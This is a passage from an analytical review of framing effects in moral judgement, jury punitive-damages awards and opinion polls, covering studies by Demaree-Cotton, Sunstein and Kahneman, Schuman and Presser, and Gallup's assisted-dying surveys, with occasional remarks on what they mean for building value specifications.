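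Her choice of experiments affects the figure. She excluded studies that asked people what to choose instead of what is morally right, including the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments. By her method, the original disease problem would score 50%, and the philosophers in the 2015 study would score 53%. She reasoned that choosing an action and judging its morality are different tasks, which people may well process differently. However, Horvath and Wiegmann asked participants how far they agreed with moral claims, and the disease problem still produced their largest effect. Developers who build specifications often ask people for choices, so the excluded studies are among the most relevant to them.

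### Why the gap between groups is only a minimum

The more serious problem is in the calculation. As with the lung cancer figures, the gap between two groups is only the smallest possible share of people who would change. Imagine 100 people who would respond to two wordings of Switch like this:

| | "Save the five" | "Kill the one" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | approve | disapprove |
| The other 50 people | disapprove | approve |
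| Total approving | 50 | 50 |

If half of a group would approve only under the "saving" wording and the other half only under the "killing" wording, an experimenter who showed each wording to a random half of the group would expect to find 50% approval for both and no framing effect. Demaree-Cotton's method would then put the share of stable answers at 100%, even though everyone in the group would change their answer if the wording changed.

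In general, let a be the share of people who would approve only under the "save" wording, and b the share who would approve only under the "kill" wording. The gap between the groups is a − b, because the two kinds of change partly cancel out. The share of people who would change is a + b, which means that

$$\text{share who change} = \text{gap} + 2b$$

Demaree-Cotton's figure is correct only if b is zero, meaning that nobody whose answer goes against one frame changes it in the other. She says she expects this, but an experiment that shows each person one frame can't test it. In her own example of 90% and 20%, the share who change could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The uncertainty is much greater when the gap between the two percentages is small. In the 2012 study, where 70% rated the trolley cases equally in one order and 54% in the other, the share could be anywhere from 16% to 76%.

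McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, made a similar objection: a difference between groups is not the probability that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgement, and it hides differences between people. They also claimed that their pooled results show moral judgements are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. That claim is harder to accept, because their main estimate also compares groups. If answers are split fairly evenly, their average d of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points, close to her 20. Their estimate corrected for publication bias corresponds to about 10. The two analyses therefore roughly agree about the gap, and neither can show how many people would have changed their answers under the other frame.

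Within-subject experiments can measure switches in both directions. When McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions of the disease problem, about 20% of participants switched in the usual direction, but the overall shift was 16 points. The share who switched in the opposite direction, b, must therefore have been about 4%, so about 24% changed their answer in all. Demaree-Cotton's method would have missed about a third of them.

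In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) took the same approach with four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that, overall, their results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. This is a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's original argument, which was about moral intuitions in general.

Showing people both frames has its own problems. Some participants repeat their first answer to appear consistent, and others may change theirs but would have done so even if the wording had stayed the same. Such changes also count against the reliability of their judgements, but the frame didn't cause them. Researchers can separate these changes from framing effects by asking some questions again in identical words.

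Researchers could also use a repeated design to answer a question Demaree-Cotton raises about her own figure. If 20% of answers depend on the frame, everyone might be affected about a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people might always be affected and the rest never. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between. The difference matters to anyone who wants reliable judges, because only in the second case could researchers find the affected people and discount their answers.

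### How much unreliability is too much

Even an exact count of the people whose judgements change with the frame would overstate the error that framing has to cause. If both frames are equally common, each of these people is wrong half the time. A population in which 20% of people change therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, and framing alone would produce an error rate of 45% only if 90% of people changed. This supports Demaree-Cotton's argument, because the error that framing has to cause is only half her figure of 20%.

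But it is only a lower limit, since people who never change their answer can also be wrong. A reliable judgement has to stay the same when the frame changes, but that isn't enough to make it reliable. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's collection, 46% of participants found pushing the man acceptable in one order and 48% in the other, which was not a significant difference. If the question has a correct answer, at least 46% of these people got it wrong.

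Real situations can also contain several frames at once. If each had an independent 20% chance of determining the answer, the chance that at least one did would be 49% with three frames and 67% with five. Demaree-Cotton replies to this objection that nobody had studied how several frames combine. Their effects may well overlap, because someone who resists one frame might resist the others too.

She also thinks that the experiments exaggerate the problem for everyday morality. Trolley dilemmas are strange, and the right answer is hard to see. In research on other subjects, framing has less effect when people hold strong views or have a personal stake. A person who is sure that torturing a child is wrong would probably say so under any wording. This is plausible, but it defends judgements that need little defence. People usually seek moral advice when they are unsure, and framing seems to have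 the most influence in those cases.

Sinnott-Armstrong could also reply that if we need evidence about framing before we can trust a moral judgement, the judgement seems to rest on that evidence, which would be enough to refute intuitionism. Demaree-Cotton answers that ruling out a reason for doubt is different from supplying a reason for belief. Someone who checks that a thermometer is working is entitled to trust its reading, but she could not have worked out the temperature from the check. The comparison supports Demaree-Cotton on this point, although it also implies that once doubts have arisen, somebody has to check whether the judgement is reliable.

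The remaining disagreement is about how reliable moral judgement needs to be. Demaree-Cotton admits that her intuitions about whether 80% is enough are not very strong. McDonald and colleagues call this a normative question whose answer can depend on what is at stake. They say the same degree of unreliability might be acceptable where mistakes do little harm, but not where they could break apart families, friends and societies.

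The direction of the errors may matter too. In the trolley experiments, order mostly affects judgements of acts that people would otherwise permit. Demaree-Cotton suggests that we might tolerate more framing if it only made people more cautious and never led them to approve of wrong acts. But in Switch the cautious answer leaves five people to die, so whether caution is the safer mistake depends on the moral question the dilemma was meant to settle.

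## Punitive damages and public causes judged alone or beside another kind of harm

When people judge two trolley cases in a row, the first affects how they judge the second. But people often judge a case on its own. An American jury setting punitive damages against a company hears only about that company, and lawyers may not tell it what other juries have awarded. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue that people who judge cases this way produce a pattern of judgements that they would reject if they saw all of it. The *Stanford Law Review* published the paper in 2002 with replies from other legal scholars.

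In separate evaluation, people judge a case on its own, and in joint evaluation they judge it beside another. If their judgement of the case differs between the two, that counts as a framing effect, since only the setting changes. Sunstein and colleagues use the term "judgement reversal" for cases where two judgements each seem sensible separately, but people feel a need to adjust or reverse them after seeing them together.

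### Why an eagle is large and a cabin is small

People can be expected to call an eagle large and a cabin small, though nobody thinks eagles are bigger than cabins. Each question brings to mind other things of the same kind, birds or buildings, and people judge the object's size against those. Sunstein and colleagues call this normalisation.

They think the same thing happens when people judge harm. Suppose a six-year-old sets fire to his pyjamas while playing with matches and spends several weeks in hospital with burns. Most people can say how severe this is without asking what to compare it with, because other household accidents come to mind. A ruined reputation or a fall in the number of dolphins doesn't bring such comparisons to mind. Feelings seem to work this way too. A dinner guest who pushes his plate away and mutters an insult about the hostess may cause more indignation than an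 official whose misconduct does far more damage, because people compare the guest with other guests and the official with other officials.

In category-bound judgement, people compare a fraud only with other frauds, and an injury only with other injuries. Sunstein and colleagues believe, without formal evidence, that most people rank physical injury above financial loss, and harm to humans above harm to other species. People don't use that ranking when they judge a fraud or an injury alone. They use it when the two are side by side, because the difference in kind is then the most obvious thing about them. Judgements of two injuries shouldn't shift in this way, since people were already comparing both with other injuries.

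### The experiment with Texan jurors

To test this, the researchers recruited 1,035 people in Travis County, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. Participants judged cases in which a jury might award punitive damages, which are payments added to compensation in order to punish and deter. Each pair had one case of physical injury and one of financial loss. In one pair, a drug company had sold allergy pills in a bottle labelled childproof, although the cap didn't meet the federal standard. A five-year-old girl swallowed most of the pills, which permanently damaged her respiratory system. In the other case, a car maker had sold a leasing firm 1,000 cars without disclosing that it had repainted them, and the firm said it lost business when the news came out. Internal memos showed that both companies knew what they were doing. Each had annual profits of about $150 million and had already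 been ordered to pay $500,000 in compensation.

Participants also judged pairs of public causes, one addressing a threat to human health and the other a threat to the environment. One pair was skin cancer checks for farm workers and the protection of dolphin breeding grounds. Economists use questions like these to put a price on things that nobody buys or sells, a method called contingent valuation.

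Each participant first judged one legal case and one cause alone. They then saw the other member of each pair, said whether it deserved more, less or the same, and judged it on the same scale as before. A third of the participants used rating scales, from 0 to 8 for punishment and from 0 to 6 for the satisfaction they would get from contributing to the cause. The rest named a sum of money.

Averaged over the three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they judged it beside a financial case. The median rose in all three injury cases, but the median award for financial harm did not change significantly in any of its three. Ratings of punishment followed the same pattern. Both measures for public causes did too, with support for the health programmes rising sharply when people judged them beside an environmental one.

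Earlier research on comparison offers an explanation for the lopsided result. People say that China differs more from North Korea than North Korea does from China, and a contrast generally looks bigger when people are asked about the more prominent thing. Participants were always asked about the second case, so putting an injury second raised its award more than putting a financial loss second lowered its award.

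The answers in dollars matter most for the theory. "Large" is a relative word, so a person who calls an eagle large but doesn't call a cabin large has made no mistake. But her estimates of their sizes in centimetres shouldn't depend on which other objects came to mind. Dollars are supposed to work like centimetres, yet the awards shifted in much the same way as the ratings. Sunstein and colleagues infer that the outrage itself had changed, not just the words people used for it.

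The experiment doesn't fully establish this. The $1 million and $2.25 million awards came from different people, so the comparison has the usual limits of a between-subjects design. Part of the rise could also come from people keeping their two awards consistent. Someone who has just awarded $1 million against the car maker and thinks the drug company behaved worse has to award more against the drug company to show it, even if the first case didn't change her opinion of the second. But the same process should have lowered financial awards when they came second, and they hardly changed.

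Participants also never had a chance to revise their first award. They weren't asked whether they would reject their own pattern of answers, though it is reasonable to guess that they would.

### From outrage to dollars

Even people who agree about how bad an act was may disagree about the sum. In an earlier experiment on personal injury cases, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found substantial agreement about how outrageous a defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be, but the dollar awards were much more erratic. The 2001 paper calls this the translation problem, and describes an award with a simple formula:

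$$\text{award} = \text{outrageousness} \times \text{severity of harm} \times \text{translation factor}$$

The first two terms give the strength of the wish to punish, and the translation factor converts it into money. People's moral intuitions supply the first two terms but are little help with the translation factor. Few people have any sense of whether the damages for a grossly reckless act should be $50,000 or $1 million, and choosing the length of a prison sentence is hard for the same reason.

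The same problem arises in experiments where people rate the brightness of lights with whatever numbers they like. One person rates two lights 10 and 2, and another rates them 40 and 8. They agree that the first light is five times as bright as the other, but the second person uses numbers four times as large for no particular reason.

Suppose two juries would agree that case A deserves 20 units of punishment and case B deserves 10. The first jury hears A and treats a unit as $50,000, so it awards $1 million. The second hears B and treats a unit as $500,000, so it awards $5 million. The less serious case receives an award five times as large, even though the juries agree on how much punishment each case deserves.

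Discussion among jurors can raise punitive awards. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a study in which about 3,000 people gave individual judgements and then deliberated in small juries. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. Of all the juries that awarded dollars, over a quarter awarded at least as much as their most severe member had before deliberation. In one extreme case, jurors whose individual awards ranged from $200,000 to $10 million agreed on $50 million.

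The formula also separates the translation problem from category-bound judgement. If one person sets both awards with the same factor, it cancels out of their ratio:

$$\frac{\text{award}_A}{\text{award}_B} = \frac{\text{outrageousness}_A \times \text{severity}_A}{\text{outrageousness}_B \times \text{severity}_B}$$

Comparing each person's own awards removes the arbitrary differences between people. It does not correct for normalisation, because when a person judges each case against others of its kind, the awards don't reflect how that person ranks the categories. Averaging many people's awards is worse, because those who happen to think in large sums dominate the result.

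Kelman, in *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, objects that the translation evidence concerns differences between people, which do not make any one of them incoherent. He is right about the jurors, but a legal system issues all their verdicts as its own, so the system is inconsistent even if every juror is consistent. Much the same is true of a specification that pools many people's answers.

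Legislators face the translation problem too. The 2001 paper examined federal rules that set a maximum fine of $7,000 for a serious breach of workplace safety and $25,000 for unlawfully importing a wild bird. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, replied that such figures prove little by themselves, because an employer may face further penalties under state law and agencies may enforce one rule more often than another. In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues agreed that these things matter but doubted that anyone had weighed them when setting the fines.

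### Whether real courts are incoherent

The most detailed challenge came from researchers who study actual verdicts. In *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells accept the experiment's results but find their implications puzzling. Every legal system has to turn moral judgements into money or years in prison. If people did this as badly as the experiment suggests, courts should be close to collapse, yet they work reasonably well. Juries seldom award punitive damages, mostly reserve them for intentional misconduct, and set amounts that closely follow the compensation in the same case.

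Eisenberg and his co-authors also tested the theory on court records. The theory predicts that juries, which see only one case, will set punitive damages in about the same proportion to compensation whether or not anyone was physically injured. It also predicts that judges, who see many kinds of case, will set a higher proportion when someone was injured, and that in those cases their proportion will be higher than juries'. The records supported all three predictions, including the last, which few people would have expected.

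Sunstein and colleagues welcomed the result and argued that the test had been too strict. Compensation, for example, reflects the harm but not the outrageousness of the conduct, and the cases without bodily injury may include some that people take very seriously, such as sexual harassment. They added that nobody had shown that judges spontaneously compare cases across categories. But if judges don't make such comparisons, the difference between judges and juries must have some other cause, and it no longer supports the theory.

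Their reply on predictability is stronger. They note that compensation explained less than half of the variation in punitive awards (46–47%), and that the analysis used the logarithm of each award. Logarithms make large differences look small. An award of $1 million is a hundred times one of $10,000, but the base-10 logarithms are 6 and 4.

Awards can be predictable and still incoherent. If every jury set punitive damages at exactly twice the compensation, anyone could predict the award. But a fraud that cost a wealthy investor $10 million would lead to punitive damages twenty times as large as those for an injury to a child compensated at $500,000, however outrageous each act was. Compensation tends to be larger in financial cases, so awards based on it will tend to punish financial harm more heavily.

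Later studies of court records have produced conflicting results on how juries and judges award punitive damages. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues examined thousands of trials and found that both set punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensation, though juries awarded them more often in financial cases. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found that juries award punitive damages more often than judges and in larger amounts, and that jury awards are less closely tied to compensation. Juries made 95% of the 63 awards of at least $100 million.

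The argument reached the US Supreme Court in a case about the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) recount in *Variability in Punitive Damages* that the Court worried about unpredictable juries, cut the award from $2.5 billion to $500 million, and suggested that the constitutional limit might be a one-to-one ratio with compensation. They argue that their data support neither the worry nor wide use of that ratio. A fixed ratio would make awards easier to predict, but it would also tie punishment more tightly to compensation, and Sunstein and colleagues argue that this tie makes the pattern incoherent.

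Sunstein and colleagues argue that the legal system hasn't collapsed because people don't look for inconsistency between categories and so don't notice it. They doubt that anyone would care much if a presidential candidate proved in a speech that punitive awards are far too low in some kinds of case compared with others. This explanation is believable, but it weakens their original complaint, which was that people would reject the pattern of their own judgements once they saw it. They now concede that people are "not greatly exercised" when someone points it out. That leaves only the claim that people would find the pattern embarrassing and might agree to correct it.

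### Whether joint evaluation gives the better answer

The argument for trusting the second set of awards is that people who compare have more of the relevant information in mind. A juror who sees only the car maker's conduct has no reason to think about how much more a child's lungs matter than the paint on a car, even though any juror would agree that they do. Sunstein and colleagues therefore regard the shift as an improvement in judgement. They also believe that most people, under most conditions, have more confidence in judgements they make with a wide view.

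Kelman accepts that judgements of how bad something is change with the comparison, but he denies that the change has to involve a mistake. He likens it to a well-known illusion in which a circle looks bigger among small circles than an identical one does among large circles, though the illusion does involve a mistake, about size. In his example, from the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people whose child had cheated at school or whose garage had overcharged them hardly minded, because it was nothing compared with the attacks. Kelman calls this a kind of temporary madness. Someone who meets every misfortune with the thought that it isn't cancer has lost the ability to respond properly to ordinary life. Some perspective is useful, but it isn't obvious how much is best, and a judgement isn't irrational just because a wider comparison would change it.

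In reply, Sunstein and colleagues claim only that category-bound judgement produces incoherence, and that incoherence is a problem. They deny calling such judgement irrational or claiming that a global view is always best. Kelman's reading was still understandable, because the 2001 working paper calls incoherence "unacceptable, even scandalous" and says that coherence seems to be a minimum requirement of rationality. But the paper also says that coherence can't outweigh everything else, since a system could be perfectly coherent and still punish everyone three times too harshly.

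Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the judgement is for. A parent's anger at a child who cheats serves a purpose within the family, and comparing the cheating with a terrorist attack would only get in the way. A court punishes both fraud and injury with sums of money, so its awards imply a comparison whether or not any juror made one. The choices of an agent that has to give up some of one good to protect another also imply a comparison. Kelman allows that there may be specific reasons to take a global view when setting punitive damages, though he is sceptical of the ones the paper offers.

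The authors also question whether people have a consistent set of moral intuitions for a comparison to bring out, since experiments on choice suggest that people construct many preferences on the spot. Different groups may also rank the categories differently. Shareholders might take securities fraud more seriously than other people do, for instance, and members of minorities might take racial discrimination more seriously. Even if popular opinion were coherent, it could still be the wrong standard for the law. An economist who wants punishment to deter would raise the penalty for acts that usually go undetected, but in experiments that Sunstein describes, the chance of detection did not affect people's awards.

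The choice of comparison also matters. The death of a buffalo seems minor next to the death of a person but serious next to damage to plants. If the Texan jurors had compared the childproof cap case with a murder instead of repainted cars, their awards might have gone down. The experiment gives some reason to trust how people rank an injury and a financial loss when they see them together, but very little reason to think that $2.25 million is the right amount.

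Sunstein and colleagues say that people would ideally consider many categories at once, but that no juror could do this. They add that a lawyer allowed to choose a few cases for comparison could raise or lower the award at will. Anyone who collects moral judgements side by side can also shift the answers through the choice of cases, even unintentionally.

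## Press freedom, extremist rallies and assisted dying in opinion surveys

A pollster can shift people's answers by asking one extra question first. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported an early example in 1950. When a survey asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% said yes. Among respondents who first answered a question about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union, 73% said yes.

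On its own, the question about communist journalists sounds like one about loyalty, since they work for a hostile power. After the other question, it sounds like one about reciprocity. Someone who has just said that the Soviet Union should admit American journalists would, by saying no, refuse others what she asked for her own side. The journalists and their work are the same in both cases, so the earlier question changes only what kind of issue people think they are deciding. News coverage can have the same effect, and perhaps a single word can too.

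### The same rule with two different results

The order of the questions also affected answers about American journalists. When asked about them first, 90% of respondents said the Soviet Union should let them report freely, but only 66% said so after answering the question about communists. Apparently, some people who had just refused the communists no longer demanded this freedom for Americans.

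Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the experiment on a national sample. Smith's *Conditional Order Effects* (1982) gives counts of how the same people answered both questions. The column headings in his table contradict his text, so the percentages below follow the text, which agrees with the earlier survey.

| | Question about Russian reporters first (174 people) | Question about American reporters first (170 people) |
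|---|---|---|
| Both should be admitted | 57% | 74% |
| Neither should be admitted | 33% | 14% |
| Only the Americans should be admitted | 9% | 9% |
| Only the Russians should be admitted | 1% | 3% |

About nine people in ten gave the same answer to both questions, whichever came first. But 83% of people said yes to the American question when it came first, and 57% said yes to the Russian question when it came first. So if people had answered each question without seeing the other, at least 26% would have admitted the Americans and refused the Russians. Only 9% did so after seeing both.

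Most people therefore seem to accept a rule that both countries should treat reporters alike, which Schuman called a norm of evenhandedness. But the rule only requires the two answers to match, so people could follow it by repeating their first answer, whether they had begun by refusing the Russians or by admitting the Americans. Everyone eventually saw both questions, as in the joint evaluation of legal cases, but the two groups still disagreed about whether reporters should be let in. Letting people revise their first answer might have brought the groups closer together, but the survey didn't allow this.

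The rule can also be disputed. Someone who expects Soviet reporters to be spies has a reason to treat them differently, and the 9% who would have admitted only the Americans may have had that reason. But it is hard to defend applying the rule in opposite directions depending on which question came first.

The question order also affected how much public opinion seemed to have changed. Among people asked about communist or Russian reporters first, support for admitting them was about 21 points higher in the later survey than in the one reported in 1950. Among people asked about them second, support was only about 3 points higher. A pollster who kept the same order in both surveys would therefore have reported either a large rise in tolerance or hardly any change, depending on the order used. Attitudes to communists may have softened while attitudes to reciprocity stayed much the same.

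Evenhandedness can also make people less willing to support something. Smith describes a 1982 experiment in which 43% of Americans strongly favoured a year of compulsory national service for young men when that question came first, but only 33% did when a question about young women came first. All or most of the drop came from people who opposed service for women, who may have felt they could hardly demand it of men alone.

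Evenhandedness also affects survey answers outside the United States. In *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020), Tobias Stark and colleagues tested its effect in surveys of 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. They first worked out what conditions the effect would require, then found it in the countries that met them. Its strength varied with several features of national culture, but they found no sign that education changed it. This fits the trolley experiments, in which training in philosophy gave little protection against order effects.

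### When an earlier question changes the meaning of a later one

Some order effects have a more innocent explanation, because an earlier question can change how people interpret a later one. Schuman and Presser asked a general question, whether a woman should be able to have an abortion because she wants no more children, and a specific one, whether she should be able to have one because of a birth defect. Among people who accepted abortion for a birth defect, 69% said yes to the general question when it came first, but only 56% did when it came second.

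Schuman and Presser suggested that people who have just approved abortion for birth defects subtract those cases from the general question. That can't be the whole explanation, because support on the general question fell just as much, from 19% to 6%, among people who rejected abortion for birth defects and so had nothing to subtract. Smith proposed instead that when the general question comes first, people imagine various good reasons for not wanting another child, and when it comes second, they realise that it includes no special circumstances. Stark and colleagues also doubt the subtraction explanation, because they found the effect in some countries that didn't meet the condition it requires.

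If Smith is right, the two groups were judging different options, so the shift in their answers is not a framing effect. That explanation doesn't work for the questions about reporters, because a question about American reporters in Moscow gives people no reason to reinterpret one about communist reporters in the United States.

### Whose answers move

Another of Smith's examples shows that an earlier question can affect people differently depending on what they already think. Respondents rated their confidence in major companies either before or after reading six pessimistic statements about society, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed that the rich get richer, 23% had a great deal of confidence when the question about companies came first and 12% when it came second. Among those who disagreed, the figure was 39% in both orders. The statements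 seem to have led respondents to treat the question about companies as one about fairness, which lowered confidence only among people who thought society was unfair.

People who rejected all six statements moved the other way, from 40% to 51%. This group had only 108 people, so the rise could be due to chance. If the rise was real, some of the changes cancelled out in the overall figure.

Confidence fell most, from 33% to 10%, among people who agreed with exactly three of the six statements. Smith suspected that many of them had no firm opinion and had answered almost at random, which would have made them easy to sway. He looked for other signs of this, such as less education, and found little. In a similar experiment on taxes, however, 33% of the middle group were non-voters, compared with 22% of all respondents. He called the explanation plausible but unproven.

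There is better evidence that some people answer without having an opinion. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe two surveys about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have known about. About 30% gave a view anyway. When the questionnaire offered a "no opinion" option, the figure fell to 10% or less. Some of those who changed their answer about the reporters may likewise have had no settled view, in which case their values on this subject are underdetermined.

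Kalton and Schuman report that many experiments found no question-order effect, even when the questions were on closely related subjects. The questions about reporters may be an extreme case, because the first commits people to a principle that applies directly to the second. Smith thought effects of this kind were probably the strongest.

### A Ku Klux Klan rally as free speech or public order

News organisations present an event as a particular kind of issue before any pollster asks about it. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist organisation. One story presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who saw the free speech story were more tolerant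 of the Klan. A second experiment produced the same result with a simulated electronic news service.

The researchers also tried to find out how the stories worked. A news story might make an idea more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind more easily. Viewers of the public order story would then think of broken windows and forget about the First Amendment. Alternatively, viewers might have both ideas in mind whichever story they see, but give them different weights. The second explanation can be written as a simple sum:

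$$\text{tolerance} = w_{\text{speech}} \times s + w_{\text{order}} \times o$$

Here s is how strongly free speech counts in favour of the rally, o is how strongly public order counts against it (a negative number), and each w is the importance the person gives that consideration. Suppose s is 3, o is −2 and both weights are 0.5. Tolerance is then 1.5 − 1.0, or 0.5, so the person would allow the rally. If the public order story raises the weight of order to 0.8, tolerance becomes 1.5 − 1.6, or −0.1, and she would ban it. She still believes as strongly as before that the rally is an exercise of free speech and that it threatens public order.

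Nelson and colleagues found evidence that framing changes the weight people give to each consideration. The stories changed how important people thought public order was, but not how accessible the ideas of free speech and public order were relative to each other. If the problem were accessibility, a questionnaire could fix it by reminding everyone of both considerations. Reminders would do much less for people who already have both in mind but have changed their minds about which matters more. However, the evidence against accessibility is only that the study found no difference, and a more sensitive test might have detected one.

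The stories may have informed people as well as framed the issue. A report that dwells on disorder suggests that disorder is likely, and someone who had expected a peaceful rally would be right to become less tolerant after watching the report. The finding about importance partly answers this objection, because learning that disorder is likely is different from caring more about order. But people may say public order is more important in a particular case because they now expect more trouble. To separate the effect of framing from that of information, an experimenter could tell everyone how likely violence was before showing them either story.

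Whether the shift is a mistake depends on what people would say about the weights they give to free speech and public order. Both matter, and few people have an exact rule for trading one against the other. A viewer who gives order a weight of 0.8 hasn't misunderstood anything, but she can't easily defend both of her answers if they differ only because of which channel she watched.

### "Painless means" and "suicide"

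The polling organisation Gallup has for many years asked Americans two different questions about doctors who help patients die. Carroll (2006) explains in *Public Continues to Support Right-to-Die for Terminally Ill Patients* that half the respondents get each question. One asks whether the law should allow doctors to "end the patient's life by some painless means". The other asks whether it should allow them to "assist the patient to commit suicide". In 2013, about 70% said yes to the first and 51% to the second.

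"Painless means" suggests medicine, where people usually ask whether the patient is suffering and has agreed, while "suicide" suggests something many people condemn for religious or other reasons. In *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia*, Yi reports that only 22% of Americans consider suicide morally acceptable, and thinks the stigma of the word probably lowers support.

But the 2013 gap was unusually large. Support under the "suicide" wording was 51% that year, well below its 1996 to 2014 average of 58%, and it was back at 58% in 2014. By 2024 the gap had narrowed to five points, with 71% support under the "painless means" wording and 66% under the "suicide" wording. If each question went to about 500 people, as is usual when Gallup splits a sample of 1,000, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

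Nearly all of this change came from the "suicide" question. As more states made the practice legal, people may have come to think of "doctor-assisted suicide" as the name of a medical procedure instead of a kind of suicide. Yi's regional figures only partly fit this explanation. The West has most of the states that allow the practice, and 66% of people there call it morally acceptable, compared with 39% in the South, where no state allows it. But the figure is 60% in the Midwest, where no state allows it either.

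### Whether Gallup's questions ask about the same thing

Critics can object that the two questions describe different acts, and the full wording in Gallup's *Americans' Views on Euthanasia and Doctor-Assisted Suicide* shows that they are right:

| | "Painless means" question | "Suicide" question |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | incurable disease | incurable disease and severe pain |
| Who makes the request | patient and family | patient |
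| What the doctor does | ends the patient's life | helps the patient to commit suicide |

A person could consistently say yes to one question and no to the other. She might, for instance, think that a doctor should act only if the family agrees, or worry that a suicide would not be painless.

Two of the three differences should push answers in the opposite direction, though. Only the "suicide" question mentions severe pain, which is a reason to help the patient, yet that question gets less support. American law also treats it as more serious for a doctor to end a patient's life than to help the patient do it. According to Yi, 11 US jurisdictions allow doctor-assisted suicide, while no state allows euthanasia, in which the doctor carries out the final act. Gallup noted the mismatch in 2018 and suggested the phrase "commit suicide" as a possible cause.

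So the gap doesn't measure the effect of the word "suicide" alone. The family's agreement and the promise of painlessness may explain part of it. But the word may also have lowered support by more than the gap suggests, if the mention of severe pain raised support and offset part of the word's effect. A proper test would change only "commit suicide" in the second question, perhaps to "end his or her own life". Kalton and Schuman make a similar point about opinion questions in general. A close reading sometimes, but not always, finds a small difference in content that explains a large difference in answers.

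The change over time is harder to explain with this objection. If fixed differences between the acts caused the gap, it should have stayed roughly the same unless people's views about those differences changed. Americans may now care less about the family's consent, but it seems more likely that "doctor-assisted suicide" now brings different things to mind.

Answers also differ when the question is about law instead of morality. In the 2024 figures, 66% said that doctor-assisted suicide should be legal, but only 53% called it morally acceptable. The gap isn't a framing effect, because many people think the law should allow some things that are wrong. But a developer who wants an agent to give moral advice would get the wrong specification from a question about legality, however well it was worded.

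### Comparing groups instead of counting answers

Kalton and Schuman say that experienced analysts are wary of taking overall percentages too seriously and compare groups instead. These comparisons assume that a change of wording affects all groups equally. If the word "suicide" lowered support by ten points in every group, for example, the difference between Democrats and Republicans would stay the same. Stark and colleagues found strong evidence for this assumption in their surveys.

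In 2005, Gallup found that 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported euthanasia, while 57% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans supported doctor-assisted suicide. Support for doctor-assisted suicide was therefore 22 points lower among Democrats and 13 points lower among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 14 points to 5. Depending on which question they asked, pollsters could have described assisted dying as clearly partisan or hardly partisan at all.

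By 2024, Democrats supported the two practices about equally, so the group most affected by the wording in 2005 was among the least affected two decades later. A designer who corrected each group's answers for the effect of a word would need to keep measuring that effect over time.

### How large the effects are, and what competing frames do

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Across all contexts they found medium-sized effects (a d of about 0.5) on attitudes and emotions. The same rough conversion used for the Bradley-Terry scale allows a comparison with the surveys above:

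| Question | Less favourable frame | More favourable frame | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters, reported in 1950 | 36% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Russian reporters, later survey | 57% | 76% | 0.49 |
| Assisted dying, 2013 | 51% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Assisted dying, 2024 | 66% | 71% | 0.13 |

The 1950 effect was unusually large, as was the effect in the original disease problem. The effects in the later reporters survey and the 2013 Gallup poll were close to the typical size for political framing, although the Gallup figures may also reflect differences between the acts themselves.

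Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had negligible effects on behaviour. Framing changes what people say about an issue much more than what they do about it. A specification built from stated values is therefore exposed to framing, while one built from records of behaviour might not be. But behaviour may be hard to change for reasons unrelated to values. A person who becomes more tolerant of a rally after watching the news may still not bother to write to the council.

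Most experiments show each person one frame, but people who follow politics usually hear several. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in more realistic studies where frames competed. They conclude that politicians and other elites have limited power to sway people by framing, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars think.

The conclusion about limited power seems right wherever both sides get a hearing. The conclusion about competence needs more evidence, because competing frames could produce small effects by cancelling out. In the example of the Klan rally, the public order story raised the weight of order from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed tolerance from 0.5 to −0.1. If a free speech story then raised the weight of speech from 0.5 to 0.7, tolerance would return to 0.5. An experimenter would find no effect, although each story had changed the person's mind. The person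 would also have reached a different answer if one story had been more persuasive or if she had trusted one source more.

Researchers know less about how a frame's source influences its effect. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) tested whether that effect depends on the source and audience sharing an identity. They concluded that shared identity deserves more study, but their experiment with competing frames gave only mixed support to their hypotheses.

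People may also resist framing because they have already chosen a side. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) describe a survey experiment they ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by moving closer to the party they already favoured, whichever side the frame supported. Their answers were harder to change than answers about an unfamiliar issue would have been, but this may have been due more to party loyalty than to a considered view of immigration.

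## The same decision labelled as business, as ethics or as generosity

Framing had negligible effects on behaviour in the political experiments that Amsalem and Zoizner pooled. In economic games, where people divide small sums of money, changing the label often changes what they do. But their behaviour can change without their values changing. A player who becomes less generous may care less about the other person, or may expect less generosity in return. Researchers can therefore learn about values from experiments on labels only if they measure separately what people do, what they expect others to do and what they say is right.

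### A weak penalty for polluting

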